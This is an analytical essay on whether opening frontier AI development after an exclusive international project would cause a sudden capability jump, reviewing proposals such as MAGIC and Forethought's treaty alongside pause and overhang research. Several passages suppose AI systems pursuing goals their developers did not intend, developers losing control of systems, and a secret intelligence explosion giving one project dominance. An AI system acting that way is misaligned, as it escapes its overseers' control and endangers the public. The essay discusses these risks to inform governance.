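# Capability overhang after an exclusive international AI project: would opening frontier development cause a sudden jump?

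## What an exclusive phase is and what could build up during it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems. A handful of companies build them, at great expense, by running very large numbers of specialised chips for months. Some writers on AI governance would give this work to a single international project and make it illegal for anyone else to train systems of the same class. No such project exists. Its advocates have written much less about how the ban might end than about how the project might start. By the time it ended, the companies and states under the ban could have more and better chips, more knowledge of how to use them, and more money to spend. If they all used those resources at once, AI capabilities might jump in a way that nobody had prepared for.

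The *exclusive phase* is the period in which only the international project, "the body", may develop frontier AI. *Outsiders* are the companies and states barred from doing so, including member states acting on their own. *Opening* is the end of exclusivity. A *post-opening jump* is a burst of capability gains, faster than the earlier trend, as outsiders use what they built up during the exclusive phase. Most research on the subject concerns pauses or slowdown agreements, and its findings do not always apply to an exclusive body.

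### The proposals and their end provisions

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) calls this arrangement an International Monopoly, in which one organisation controls the cutting edge of a technology. It traces the idea to the first years of nuclear weapons, when the American Acheson–Lilienthal Report concluded that inspection alone could not give rival states security and planned for an international monopoly instead. For AI, the paper suggests that a monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than limits that every great power must prove it is keeping, though states might have to give up some national sovereignty.

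*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the purest version of an exclusive phase for AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to train advanced models. Its member states would prohibit every other training run above a set size, and the paper suggests 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs during training). Cloud-computing companies would enforce the limit, since they already track the size of the jobs they host. Members would also keep a directory of advanced chips and impose export controls on states that stayed out or broke the rules. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical images, would continue as before. MAGIC's researchers would begin with models at the level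 of GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, and try to build safer ones of equal ability. They would move slowly to more capable models if they succeeded, and otherwise stop and wait for new evidence.

Hausenloy and colleagues give this monopoly no expiry date, renewal vote or exit clause. The only change they foresee is a tighter ban. They say MAGIC should lower the limit on the size of training runs over time, because better algorithms let a smaller run produce the same capability.

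Two companion texts come closer to an answer. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) would allow MAGIC's researchers and world leaders to develop powerful AI once they have compelling evidence that they can do so safely. This permission seems to apply only to the consortium, not to outsiders. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), a draft treaty, goes further. It says an international agency "may" lift the limit if it acquires compelling evidence that it can safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. The agency's own competence is an odd reason to free everyone else, because one careful developer's success does not make the others careful. The parties would also review the limit at least once a year, and any state could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The withdrawal clause probably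 matters most for a sudden opening, because a state with large data centres could be legally free of the limit in half a year, and its rivals would then have reason to follow.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, proposes a different kind of design, which its author presents as work in progress. The founding members would be the United States, four close allies and four countries that the chip industry depends on, with the United States holding 52% of the votes. The limit on training outside the project would start at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's. Members could exceed it with the project's approval, under oversight to verify that the resulting models could not meaningfully automate AI research. Countries outside the project would also have to stay below the limit or lose all AI-related trade.

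Forethought wants "at least a short-term monopoly" so that the developer has room to slow down at dangerous moments, above all during an intelligence explosion, the rapid, self-reinforcing progress that might occur when AI systems do the research that improves AI. That need could pass, and the treaty would be an interim arrangement. Definitive terms would have to follow within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. It is open whether those terms would keep the project exclusive. Votes to release a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) or to pass intellectual property to private companies could partly open the field. Each would need two-thirds of the vote, so the United States could block either alone. In a footnote to the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the author reports having become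 more hesitant about such a project, partly because they now think an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is more likely to be fairly muted.

The interim-then-definitive structure comes from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global communications satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how that arrangement ended. The interim agreements of 1964 ruled out separate regional systems. The definitive ones, in force from 1973, kept the language of a single system but added a procedure for setting up others. Domestic satellites began to compete in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Its monopoly had no clear end date, and if an AI body went the same way, outsiders would have no single opening date to wait for.

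An exclusive phase could still end abruptly. *Cruxes for overhang*, a post from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists several ways any limit on training could end suddenly: a government lets it lapse on its expiry date, a built-in condition for ending it is met, a court strikes it down, or political leaders repeal it after a shock such as a rival's unexpected success. A developer might also evade it. The post concerns national policy as much as treaties, but each of these has an equivalent for an international body.

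### Measuring what outsiders could do

*Training compute* is the total number of calculations used to train a model. *Inference* is running a finished model to serve its users, often on the same kind of chips used for training. *Algorithmic progress* means improvements in method that reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also treats it as an increase in the capability reached with a fixed amount of compute.

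*Effective compute* combines the two quantities. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) defines it as the raw computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without any new algorithms. A developer that doubles its training compute and triples the efficiency of its algorithms has six times as much effective compute as before.

Money enters one step earlier. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write performance as a chain of two functions. Hardware price-performance turns dollars into calculations, and algorithmic efficiency turns calculations into performance. If each improvement acts as a simple multiplier, the chain reduces to a product:

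effective compute = spending × calculations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Over a two-year exclusive phase, the calculations a dollar buys would roughly double if chips kept to the trend that Pilz and colleagues report. If methods also became three times as efficient each year, the bottom of the range of estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026), and an outsider learned of all the improvements, they would contribute a factor of 9. (By the same arithmetic, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a training job that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024.) The outsider's unchanged budget would then buy 2 × 9 = 18 times as much effective compute as at the start. If investors had also tripled the budget, the figure would be 54.

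*Overhang* is the gap between what actors could train with the resources they have and what the rules have let them train. AI Impacts measures it in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute. An actor who could run a 10^27 FLOP training job but is limited to 10^24 FLOP has an overhang of three orders of magnitude. The factor of 54 is about 1.7 orders of magnitude.

How much of that 1.7 orders of magnitude counts as overhang depends on whether the body lowers the compute limit over time. If the limit stays at a fixed number of FLOP, outsiders can use better algorithms in the models they are still allowed to train, and those models improve ninefold in effective compute. The gap between what outsiders do and what they could do without the limit then widens only by the gains in hardware and spending, a factor of 6. If the body lowers the limit to hold outsiders' capability constant,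 as Hausenloy and colleagues recommend, the gap widens by the full factor of 54. Lowering the limit keeps the ban effective but adds algorithmic progress to the overhang, while a fixed limit lets outsiders' capability rise gradually throughout the exclusive phase.

A large overhang does not by itself produce a large jump. AI Impacts describes two simplified models of what happens when a developer stops enlarging its training runs and later resumes. In the first, progress follows an underlying curve, and the developer catches up to where it would have been. In the second, the developer resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, so a two-year stop delays progress by two years. AI Impacts places the truth somewhere between the two but does not specify where. One reason to doubt full catch-up is that developers learn by iterating, and a 10^28 FLOP run goes better for a team that did a 10^27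 FLOP run the year before. A sudden jump therefore requires both a restriction that ends abruptly and resources that their owners can quickly convert into capability.

### Chips, ideas and capital

The stock behind an overhang has three parts, and they behave differently under a ban.

Outsiders could keep buying chips during a ban on frontier training, and would still want them for inference, narrow systems and models below the limit. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause between two rival powers, divides a developer's compute between serving customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. At full speed, 45% goes to customers, 50% to research on stronger models and 5% to safety. In the model, the total stock of chips keeps growing when research on stronger models stops. Developers could, in principle, quickly switch chips from serving customers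 to training. Under MAGIC, members would track chips and keep them from uncooperative states. Under Forethought's treaty, the right to buy frontier chips is one of the rewards of membership, and the plan envisages an expansion of chip production. Forethought's treaty would therefore probably leave outsiders with more hardware on the day of opening, much of it in the members' own territory.

Ideas are the hardest part to contain. They include published methods, unpublished tricks and the skill of people who have run large training jobs. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that software and data are easy to copy, share and steal. A limit on training runs would not stop the search for new methods, since much of it takes place at small scale; *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress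 dramatically. But what outsiders find at small scale may be less useful than it looks. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), some gains in efficiency may appear only at large scale, which favours whoever has the most compute, and that could well be the body during an exclusive phase. Skill can also decay or remain unavailable to outsiders, as under MAGIC, whose scientists would sign non-compete clauses that keep them from similar work after they leave.

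Capital means the money that investors, companies and governments could commit to training once the law allowed it, plus what they had already spent on buildings and power supply. It is the most liquid of the three and the most sensitive to expectations. Investors have reason to build early if they think opening is near, but will put their money elsewhere if they expect the ban to last for decades. The vagueness of the provisions for ending the ban therefore affects how much capital builds up, as well as when it is released.

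The effects of money, chips and methods multiply, so a shortage of one limits the use of the others. For example, a company with ample money but no chips has to wait for factories to make them, and a company with outdated methods gets little from the chips it has.

### Reaching the frontier and passing it

If the body has been working throughout the exclusive phase, two jumps are possible, though writers on overhang often speak of only one. Outsiders might rise to the level the body has already reached, and either an outsider or the body might go beyond any level reached before.

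This distinction builds on the work of Pilz and colleagues, who describe two effects of cheaper compute and better algorithms. An *access effect* lowers the cost of any given level of performance, so more actors can reach it. For example, training a program to sort images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A *performance effect* raises the performance each actor can get for a given investment, and the largest investors use it to find new capabilities first. An exclusive phase holds back both effects among outsiders, and opening frontier development would release them.

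Reaching the body's frontier and moving beyond it carry different dangers. When outsiders reach the frontier, many actors, some of them careless or hostile, gain capabilities that only one closely guarded institution had. But the body already has experience with those capabilities, and may have tested them, warned governments and prepared defences. Nobody has experience with capabilities beyond the frontier, and competition would have returned just as developers began to build them.

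Which of the two dominates depends heavily on how far the body advanced the frontier. Suppose the outsider with 54 times its old effective compute started level with the frontier. If the body has since multiplied the frontier's effective compute by 100, the outsider is still behind on opening day, and its whole jump consists of catching up. If the body has managed only a factor of 10, the outsider could pass it by a factor of about five. The proposals point to opposite ends of this range. Forethought wants its project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, which should keep it ahead of any single outsider for a while. MAGIC's researchers might spend years making GPT-4-level systems safe and might then stop. That would leave many capabilities just above the body's frontier undeveloped, and any large company could reach them on opening day.

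Catching up should also be the quicker of the two. In Gan's model, a follower advances partly through its own research and partly through *diffusion*, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month, so it is strongest when the follower is far behind and vanishes when the two are level. In the paper's main scenario, the follower starts six months behind, and 81% of its initial progress comes from diffusion. Its catch-up time, the time it needs to reach a frontier that stands still, is 12 months at the start of a pause. After 24 months of pause it is 5.74 months, because the follower's compute has kept growing. Compute grows sixteenfold over those two years, but research speed at a given capability only quadruples, because Gan assumes a *research elasticity* of 0.5, meaning that four times the compute doubles the speed of research.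 These numbers describe an illustrative scenario with two countries and a leader that has stopped advancing. With an exclusive body, outsiders with more compute would plausibly also close a given gap sooner, and lose the help of diffusion once they had closed it.

### How an exclusive phase differs from a pause

In a full pause nobody advances. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes such a pause, which would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until adequate safeguards exist. An overhang builds up because everyone stops at roughly the same place, compute keeps growing, and everyone restarts with more of it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) works this out for a single developer, which crosses the later milestones faster after the pause than it would have at full speed without one.

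During an exclusive phase, unlike a pause, the body keeps advancing the frontier, so outsiders can fall further behind the best existing system even as their resources grow. When development opens, they may therefore be able to make a larger jump than after a pause of equal length. But the jump beyond what anyone has built may be smaller, because the body will already have built more capable systems than existed when the phase began. The body will also still have its models, staff and compute, a head start that no developer would have after a pause.

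Outsiders also learn what is possible. After a pause, a company does not know whether a training run a hundred times larger will repay its cost, but after an exclusive phase it may have seen the body's own run do so. Both proposals would spread the benefits of the body's work, MAGIC through scientific results and Forethought's project through paid access to some of its models. Investors would learn from each medical discovery or new product that a certain level of capability exists and is worth paying for. Paid access might also let outsiders improve their own methods during the ban, since AI Impacts notes that AI tools may substantially accelerate AI research. They could not make these improvements if the models had not advanced.

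Finally, knowledge could escape from the body itself. Hausenloy and colleagues worry that MAGIC, the body they propose, might find ways to get a given level of capability out of smaller models, and that anyone who applied the same techniques to the largest existing models could make them much more powerful. They would therefore vet research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries. Intelsat's members, by contrast, had free access to its inventions and technical data, and an AI body that copied this practice would give outsiders many of its methods before frontier development was opened. Pilz and colleagues observe that released model weights let others skip the cost of training altogether and cannot be recalled. If the body's weights were leaked or released, outsiders could reach its frontier while the ban on training was still in force.

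## The view that opening would cause a large and dangerous jump

Most people who predict a large jump have been writing about pauses, and some of them use the prediction to argue against pausing at all. In 2023, when campaigners were calling for a moratorium on large training runs, critics replied that a realistic pause would stop work on AI models but not on chips, which have too many other uses for governments to halt their development. Between 2006 and 2021, the amount of computation a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years. If that trend continued, better hardware alone would make AI systems at least 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. If the pause then ended all at once, developers could immediately put the whole improvement into training, instead of absorbing it gradually as they would have without a pause.

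By this reasoning, a longer pause would lead to a larger jump, which could make the pause hard to end. Governments would expect the jump and hesitate. They might extend the pause, perhaps more than once, and each extension would add to the overhang they feared. Some critics instead expected political pressure to end the pause abruptly as countries outside it caught up. An exclusive body with nearly worldwide membership seems more likely to hesitate, since fewer rivals would be free to catch up.

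*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), gives another reason to expect hesitation. When the date for launching superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives, those in charge can always decide to wait a little longer, and can do so again on every later date. Competition normally limits such delay, so Bostrom worries more about a single dominant actor or an international body with broad discretion over timing. An exclusive project would be such a body, and its members could put off opening in the same way.

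Bostrom also lists overhang among fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If hardware and algorithms keep improving during the pause, its end could bring explosive advances that are riskier than steady progress would have been. The world would also have had no chance to learn from living with weaker systems. In the extreme case, the pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, and then nobody can govern them. Bostrom does not estimate the probability or size of these effects, and he does not oppose every pause. In his models, a short pause of months or a few years is often desirable once developers have AGI and can study the real system.

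How large a jump the extra hardware would cause is a separate question. Technologies can spread abruptly when their ingredients are already in place. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) notes that the World Wide Web went quickly from an obscure technical standard to a household name because homes and offices already had computers, many with modems. But training a frontier model is much harder than buying a modem. The critics of 2023 also believed that extra compute brings diminishing returns, which was one of their reasons for expecting gradual progress without a pause. The same diminishing returns would limit what developers could do with 16 times the hardware.

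### The dry tinder argument

A newer version of the argument avoids this difficulty by adding AI systems that do AI research. Tom Davidson set it out in July 2026 in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. He criticizes Plan A, a deal proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under the deal, the United States and China would pause software progress just before an intelligence explosion while continuing to add chips. Davidson compares the two countries to people who stop a fire outside their city and then build huge structures of dry wood to help them study it. If the fire got in, it would spread much faster than if they had built nothing.

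The argument is that compute and unused methods would accumulate under Plan A. Compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and about a hundredfold again by 2040. Companies could still look for new algorithms, but they would have to publish them, and a joint consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the deal could apply all the banned techniques almost at once. As the 2030s went on, more and more companies and countries would have enough compute and software to start an intelligence explosion of their own. The accumulated compute and methods would also make an explosion faster. Davidson estimates that it would run 25 times faster if the deal broke down in 2033 and about 600 times faster if it broke down in 2040, so a process that would have taken a year might take two weeks or even a single day.

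The AI Futures Project is well aware of the problem too, so opponents are not the only ones who recognize it. The project proposes a system of mutual control over the chips to address it.

Davidson considers a deal that collapses because someone cheats, whereas opening would be lawful and probably announced. Governments could watch the large data centres, and no project would need to hide. But opening would give everyone permission on the same day, while a breakdown may begin with one defector.

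Under either MAGIC's limit or Forethought's, outsiders would also probably start with weaker models than Plan A's developers, who stop when their systems are almost ready to take over AI research. Unless outsiders obtained the body's own models, they would have to reach that point before Davidson's speed-up applied to them. The extra compute would help them reach it sooner, but governments would still have some time to react. Davidson's figures therefore fit an exclusive phase best if the body's weights leak or if the limit on outsiders has been loose.

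### Less time to test, and fewer warnings

Developers make models safer largely by trial and correction. When each system is only a little more capable than the last, they can find its faults while they are still able to fix them, and they can use older, well-tested systems to help check the new one. Critics of a pause emphasized this in 2023, and one attributed almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) to sudden jumps. After a jump, a developer might have only weeks to do testing that would otherwise have been spread over years, and the model would be far more capable than any its staff had handled.

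At least one leading developer, Google DeepMind, has based its safety planning on gradual progress. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly with compute, research effort and data, which lets the company prepare for improvements it can foresee instead of for arbitrarily powerful systems. Opening could cause trouble even if that relationship held, because compute itself would increase suddenly. In a footnote, the paper treats a sufficiently drastic acceleration as equivalent to a jump. The main assumption of such a plan could therefore fail on the day development opened.

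A jump could be dangerous even without a full intelligence explosion. In the podcast interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, considers an explosion credible but unlikely, and still sees several dangers in a temporary acceleration. AI may speed up programming and capabilities research more than safety research or governance, leaving the world less prepared for each level of capability. Society could also miss warning shots, the early failures that prompt new rules or better safeguards. People met weaker versions of cars and guns first and learned from harms they could manage. If five years of AI progress arrived in one, those early failures might never occur.

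An exclusive body could reduce this problem if it released its products steadily and told outsiders what had gone wrong. A body that spent years on GPT-4-level systems would provide far fewer lessons, and Bostrom's point about adapting to weaker systems would still apply almost in full.

According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, haste is most dangerous late in an intelligence explosion. Extra time is also most useful then, because AI systems would be more capable and could help with alignment and governance. Outsiders with a large stock of chips would move through this period especially fast.

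Speed does not obviously add danger, however. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* separates the danger of having a model in the world, which accrues each month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which accrues with each gain in capability. Suppose the monthly risk from training rises in proportion to speed. A developer who moves twice as fast then runs twice the monthly training risk for half as many months, so the total training risk stays the same, but each dangerous model is in use for less time. On these assumptions, an overhang can reduce the total risk. In the paper's illustrative scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, from 75%, even if nobody learns anything about safety during the pause. The reduction comes from passing more quickly through the later, more dangerous levels of capability.

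The result can reverse if monthly risk rises more than proportionally with speed. For example, if the monthly risk from training grew with the square of speed, a developer moving ten times as fast would face a hundred times the monthly risk for a tenth of the time, or ten times the total risk. The view that a jump after opening would be dangerous depends on risk rising in roughly this way, or on a danger other than speed. The arguments about testing and warning shots are good reasons to think risk does rise this way, but nobody has measured how it changes with speed.

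### Many actors at once

Having more actors adds a danger that does not depend on speed. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that abundant cheap hardware would let more organisations build superintelligence, possibly including small teams, and that coordination would become harder as their number grew. If ten projects each ran an independent 5% risk of losing control of their systems, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40%, compared with 5% for a single project.

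Ord warns that a moratorium could leave many actors crowded just below the threshold, ready to race when it lifts. The MAGIC proposal would allow this. Miotti describes two limits on training. Above the lower one, companies must show affirmative evidence of safety, and above the upper one, only MAGIC may train. Companies could spend the whole exclusive phase between the two limits, running the largest training jobs the law allowed. They would have experienced staff and large data centres when the ban lifted, and their next step would be to train above the upper limit.

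Ord also says that a long moratorium might instead come to seem normal, discourage speculative investment and become easier to maintain. In that case, fewer companies would be waiting to cross the threshold.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* suggests that large, well-funded teams could limit the number of actors at the frontier by spending heavily on hardware, which would probably make one of them the first to build superintelligence. An exclusive body that kept expanding could fill that role. But the paper concedes that such spending might also speed up development and leave less time for safety research, which would defeat much of the purpose of an exclusive phase.

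### The temptation to go first

Ord observes that when progress is steady, a company that starts a year behind stays roughly a year behind. If progress suddenly accelerates, the first company to reach the acceleration can in effect become many years ahead before the others respond. Davidson gives the extreme case, in which one project secretly runs an intelligence explosion and within a week has superintelligence and a lead big enough to dominate everyone else. A government might do this even if it would prefer that nobody did, because it feared that a rival was about to.

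Such fears could undermine an exclusive phase before its official end. If a head start is very valuable, an outsider has reason to begin development shortly before it is allowed, and rivals who expect this have reason to begin even earlier. Publishing the opening date might make the problem worse, since everyone would know how long they had left to get ahead.

Gan models a related temptation in a pause between two countries. Catch-up time shrinks as compute grows, so each country has less and less time to respond if the other secretly resumes development. Deterrence then takes more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than a country gains from the agreement. In the paper's example, that happens after 18.9 months, or after 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. Giving the follower as much compute as the leader cuts its initial catch-up time from 12 months to 4.4, and deterring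 it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

These figures come from assumed costs and payoffs. An exclusive body that kept advancing would be harder to catch than the halted leader in Gan's analysis, so a secret project would gain less. If the body stopped, several outsiders might have the means to overtake it.

### When the added danger matters

According to Davidson, the argument matters little if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to cause human extinction, because making it 100 times faster can add at most one percentage point to the risk. The argument matters more if the unrestrained path carries a 10% risk of extinction because a shortage of compute would prevent runaway software progress. A large stock of chips would remove that shortage, so the agreement could cause a fast intelligence explosion that would not otherwise have happened and raise the risk far above 10%.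 Davidson is still sympathetic to Plan A overall.

For an exclusive project, this comparison leaves out what the body learns during the ban. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research at the usual level cuts the danger at every later stage of development to about 36% of what it would have been. A post-opening jump would have to multiply that danger by nearly three to cancel one year of learning. The 36% figure is an assumption fitted to other people's judgments, and the learning helps only if outsiders receive it and use it. A body that kept its safety methods secret along with its models would protect them much less.

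People can therefore agree about the size of the jump and disagree about whether it counts against an exclusive phase. Someone who expects the unrestrained race to end in disaster can see a large overhang as a consequence of delay worth accepting. The 2023 critics of a pause expected gradual progress without one, so for them the overhang would create the danger that the pause was supposed to prevent. Forethought's plan for an international project comes from a writer who increasingly doubts that there will be a dramatic software-driven explosion, and who has therefore moved some way towards the critics' starting point. If those doubts are right, a large stock of chips that becomes available when development opens could do more harm than it would in a world already heading for a fast explosion.

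## The view that the jump would be small or would not happen

Predictions of a large jump assume that chips, methods and money would keep accumulating while outsiders could not use them for frontier training. Sceptics reply that people fund much of this because they expect to build frontier AI, and would fund less of it under a ban. The fullest statement of their case is *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a post drafted in August 2023 for the forum LessWrong. The post is about pauses and responds to people who thought a pause would do more harm than good.

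The author argues that those critics rely on two claims. The first is that researchers make most of their progress on alignment by studying models close to superhuman ability. The second is that the rebound after a pause would be so fast that developers would reach each level of capability knowing less about alignment than they would have without the pause. The author disputes only the second. Delay is the direct effect of a pause and overhang is a side effect, so the author thinks people should start out doubting that overhang is the larger effect, and change their minds only after looking at the details.

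### Bottlenecks on opening day

Developers need hardware, algorithms and supporting infrastructure, which includes software for very large training runs and teams of skilled people working on the same problem. The author expects a pause to lower demand for all three. Companies would spend less on designing better chips and expanding production, investors would put less into research, and fewer people would enter the field. When the pause ended, developers would be short of several inputs at once. The author would be much less surprised by a spike if a pause held back only one input and the others kept growing at their old speed.

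Many of these inputs also have to come in sequence. A company can test its software on a cluster only after the cluster is built, and can learn from a training run only after the run is finished. Developers might therefore need nearly as long to use up much of the overhang as they would have needed to make the same progress without a pause.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long it takes to add compute. A company can rent a modest number of chips almost at once. Buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building an advanced chip factory takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and putting its results to use. Investors also prefer to check the returns from each expansion before funding the next. A company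 that wanted a thousand times more compute after a ban might go through three rounds of construction, each slower than the last.

These delays apply only to new hardware, whereas an overhang consists largely of hardware that already exists. Epoch AI notes that a company can enlarge its training runs for a year or two just by taking chips from other work. Long lead times therefore support the sceptics only if the ban has already discouraged companies from building. Lead times can also shrink under pressure. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, finished a data centre with over 100,000 chips in 122 days.

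Waiting for results could slow even a developer with plenty of chips. A commenter on the Forethought post raised this against Davidson's 600-fold speed-up, since some steps take a fixed amount of time. An experiment that needs a week to give a result will take a week however many chips the developer owns. A 600-fold speed-up would fit a year of progress into about 15 hours, so all the unavoidable waiting in that year would have to total less than that. A 25-fold speed-up is easier to believe because it would leave room for about two weeks of waiting.

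An exclusive phase would avoid some of the bottlenecks that a pause creates. The body would still buy chips, a great many under Forethought's plan, so chip factories would keep producing and could sell to outsiders after opening. It would also train researchers, although MAGIC's non-compete clauses would keep their skills from outsiders. Outsiders would be more likely to lack data centres and teams with recent experience of frontier training. If the body trained few large models, as MAGIC might, the effect on suppliers would be closer to that of a pause.

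### What a limited ban leaves running

The main objection in the comments on the LessWrong post is that a realistic ban would cover only the largest training runs. One commenter estimated that a three-year pause might bring three new generations of chips, each four times better than the last, which would give 64 times as much compute for the same money. Equally fast progress in algorithms would raise the factor to 4,096, and if companies also doubled their budgets every year, it would reach about 32,000.

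Those chip figures are too high because they extrapolate from one generation of gaming cards and assume a new generation every year. If compute per dollar doubles every two years, the trend Pilz and colleagues report, it grows 2.8-fold in three years. Algorithms that become three times as efficient each year contribute a factor of 27, and the commenter's budget growth contributes a factor of 8. Multiplied together, these give an increase of about 600-fold, which is still very large. But the post questions whether companies would keep raising the amount they were willing to spend for as long as a pause lasted. Without budget growth, the increase is about 76-fold.

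The two sides also drew opposite conclusions from the chip shortage of 2023. The author took it as strong evidence against a sharp jump, reasoning that if manufacturers were cautious about expanding during a boom, they would be more cautious after losing their largest customers' orders. The commenter thought a shortage pointed to a spike, because a pause would give supply time to catch up. Others suggested that chips were short because factories take time to build, or because Nvidia, the dominant chip designer, was using its market power to limit supply. The shortage cannot show whether manufacturers would keep producing chips under a ban.

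The commenters argued more convincingly that chips would still have buyers. Nvidia built its business selling graphics cards to gamers, and companies would still need chips to serve existing models to customers. Another commenter expected new demand from robotics even if AI stopped improving, and thought existing commitments would protect research on better chips for a few years. The same commenter thought people would also be slow to leave the field, and that a pause would put many of them off only if it lasted at least five years and the whole world expected it to continue.

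The AI Futures Project has since proposed a temporary pause that would deliberately leave this demand in place. Companies would have to use all their compute to serve customers, so they could not train frontier models. They would keep their chips and revenue, and their engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models. Estimating how much hardware outsiders would keep buying under an exclusive body would require data on chip demand. The amount would depend partly on whether customers still wanted outsiders' models when the body had better ones.

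Less advanced companies could also use the time to learn. One commenter, who thought a ban on large training runs alone would produce about 90% of the feared overhang, pointed out that newcomers could reach the current knowledge of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic while those companies stood still. Investors might find the newcomers more attractive than before, because the leaders would no longer be pulling ahead. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* estimates that if the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a developer with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, expects algorithms to improve more slowly if a pause reduces research and the compute available for experiments.

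Under an exclusive body, newcomers would be catching up with the other outsiders while the body moved ahead. This would not make any one company's jump larger, but many more companies could make one. *We're Not Ready*, an essay on pauses and company safety policies, also treats a narrow ban as the dangerous case, partly because ending it might intensify the international race.

### Resuming the old rate or returning to the old trend

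Even a developer with abundant resources might not recover the time it had lost. Suppose, for simplicity, that its effective compute grows tenfold every year and that a ban stops this growth for three years. Without the ban, its effective compute would be 1,000 times the starting level after three years, 10,000 times after four and 100,000 times after five.

If the developer resumes its old rate when the ban ends, it is still at zero after three years, at one after four and at two after five. There is no jump, and it stays permanently three years behind its old trend. If it instead returns to that trend within a year, it climbs from zero to four during year four, at four times its usual pace, and then continues at the usual pace. A comment under *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay against pausing, describes a middle course in which progress gradually makes up part of the lost ground.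 A developer that made up half of it in a year would move at two and a half times its usual pace, reach 2.5 after four years and stay eighteen months behind.

Which curve is nearest depends on what made models better. AI Impacts asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained with the same amount of compute in 2018 would have been. If it would have been nearly as good, most of the improvement came from compute, and a developer with enough chips can return to the trend. If it would have been much weaker, much of the improvement came from what developers learned after 2018, and they would have to learn the equivalent after a ban.

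AI progress also supports further progress. Better models bring in revenue, attract investors and researchers, and produce data from their users. A pause interrupts this, so AI Impacts considers full catch-up even less realistic than the need for practice alone would suggest. During an exclusive phase, these benefits would continue but go mainly to the body. Outsiders who merely resumed their old rate of progress might then never catch up with the body unless its methods spread to them.

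In late 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic, which Amodei leads, had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported an estimate from the AI Futures Project's model that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly too low. It implies that the company would make up about 94% of the lost time.

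The same forecasters get a very different result for a rule that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research. That rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. It would interfere with how each model helps build the next, so the lost time would be much harder to recover.

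A limit on outsiders' training runs that left their other research alone would be more like Anthropic's delay than like the waiting period, which favours a return to the trend. But six weeks is too short for people to cancel a chip factory or change careers, and the sceptics' argument depends on decisions that people would make over years. The forecast provides little evidence about those decisions. AI Impacts doubts that close historical parallels exist, although *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looks for some.

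### Why delay could pay even with a jump

Some supporters of delay accept that a jump may happen and think the delay would still be worthwhile. The simplest reason is that a pause protects people from dangerous systems that developers would otherwise have built during that time. The LessWrong post adds an argument about the final stage of development, when models are powerful enough to teach researchers the most about alignment. People who consider this stage decisive usually expect it to be short even without a pause, perhaps two years. Researchers would therefore lose much of that time to a jump only if developers rushed through the stage in months. If the stage took eighteen months instead of two years, researchers would lose six months with the strongest models and gain the whole length of the pause for other work.

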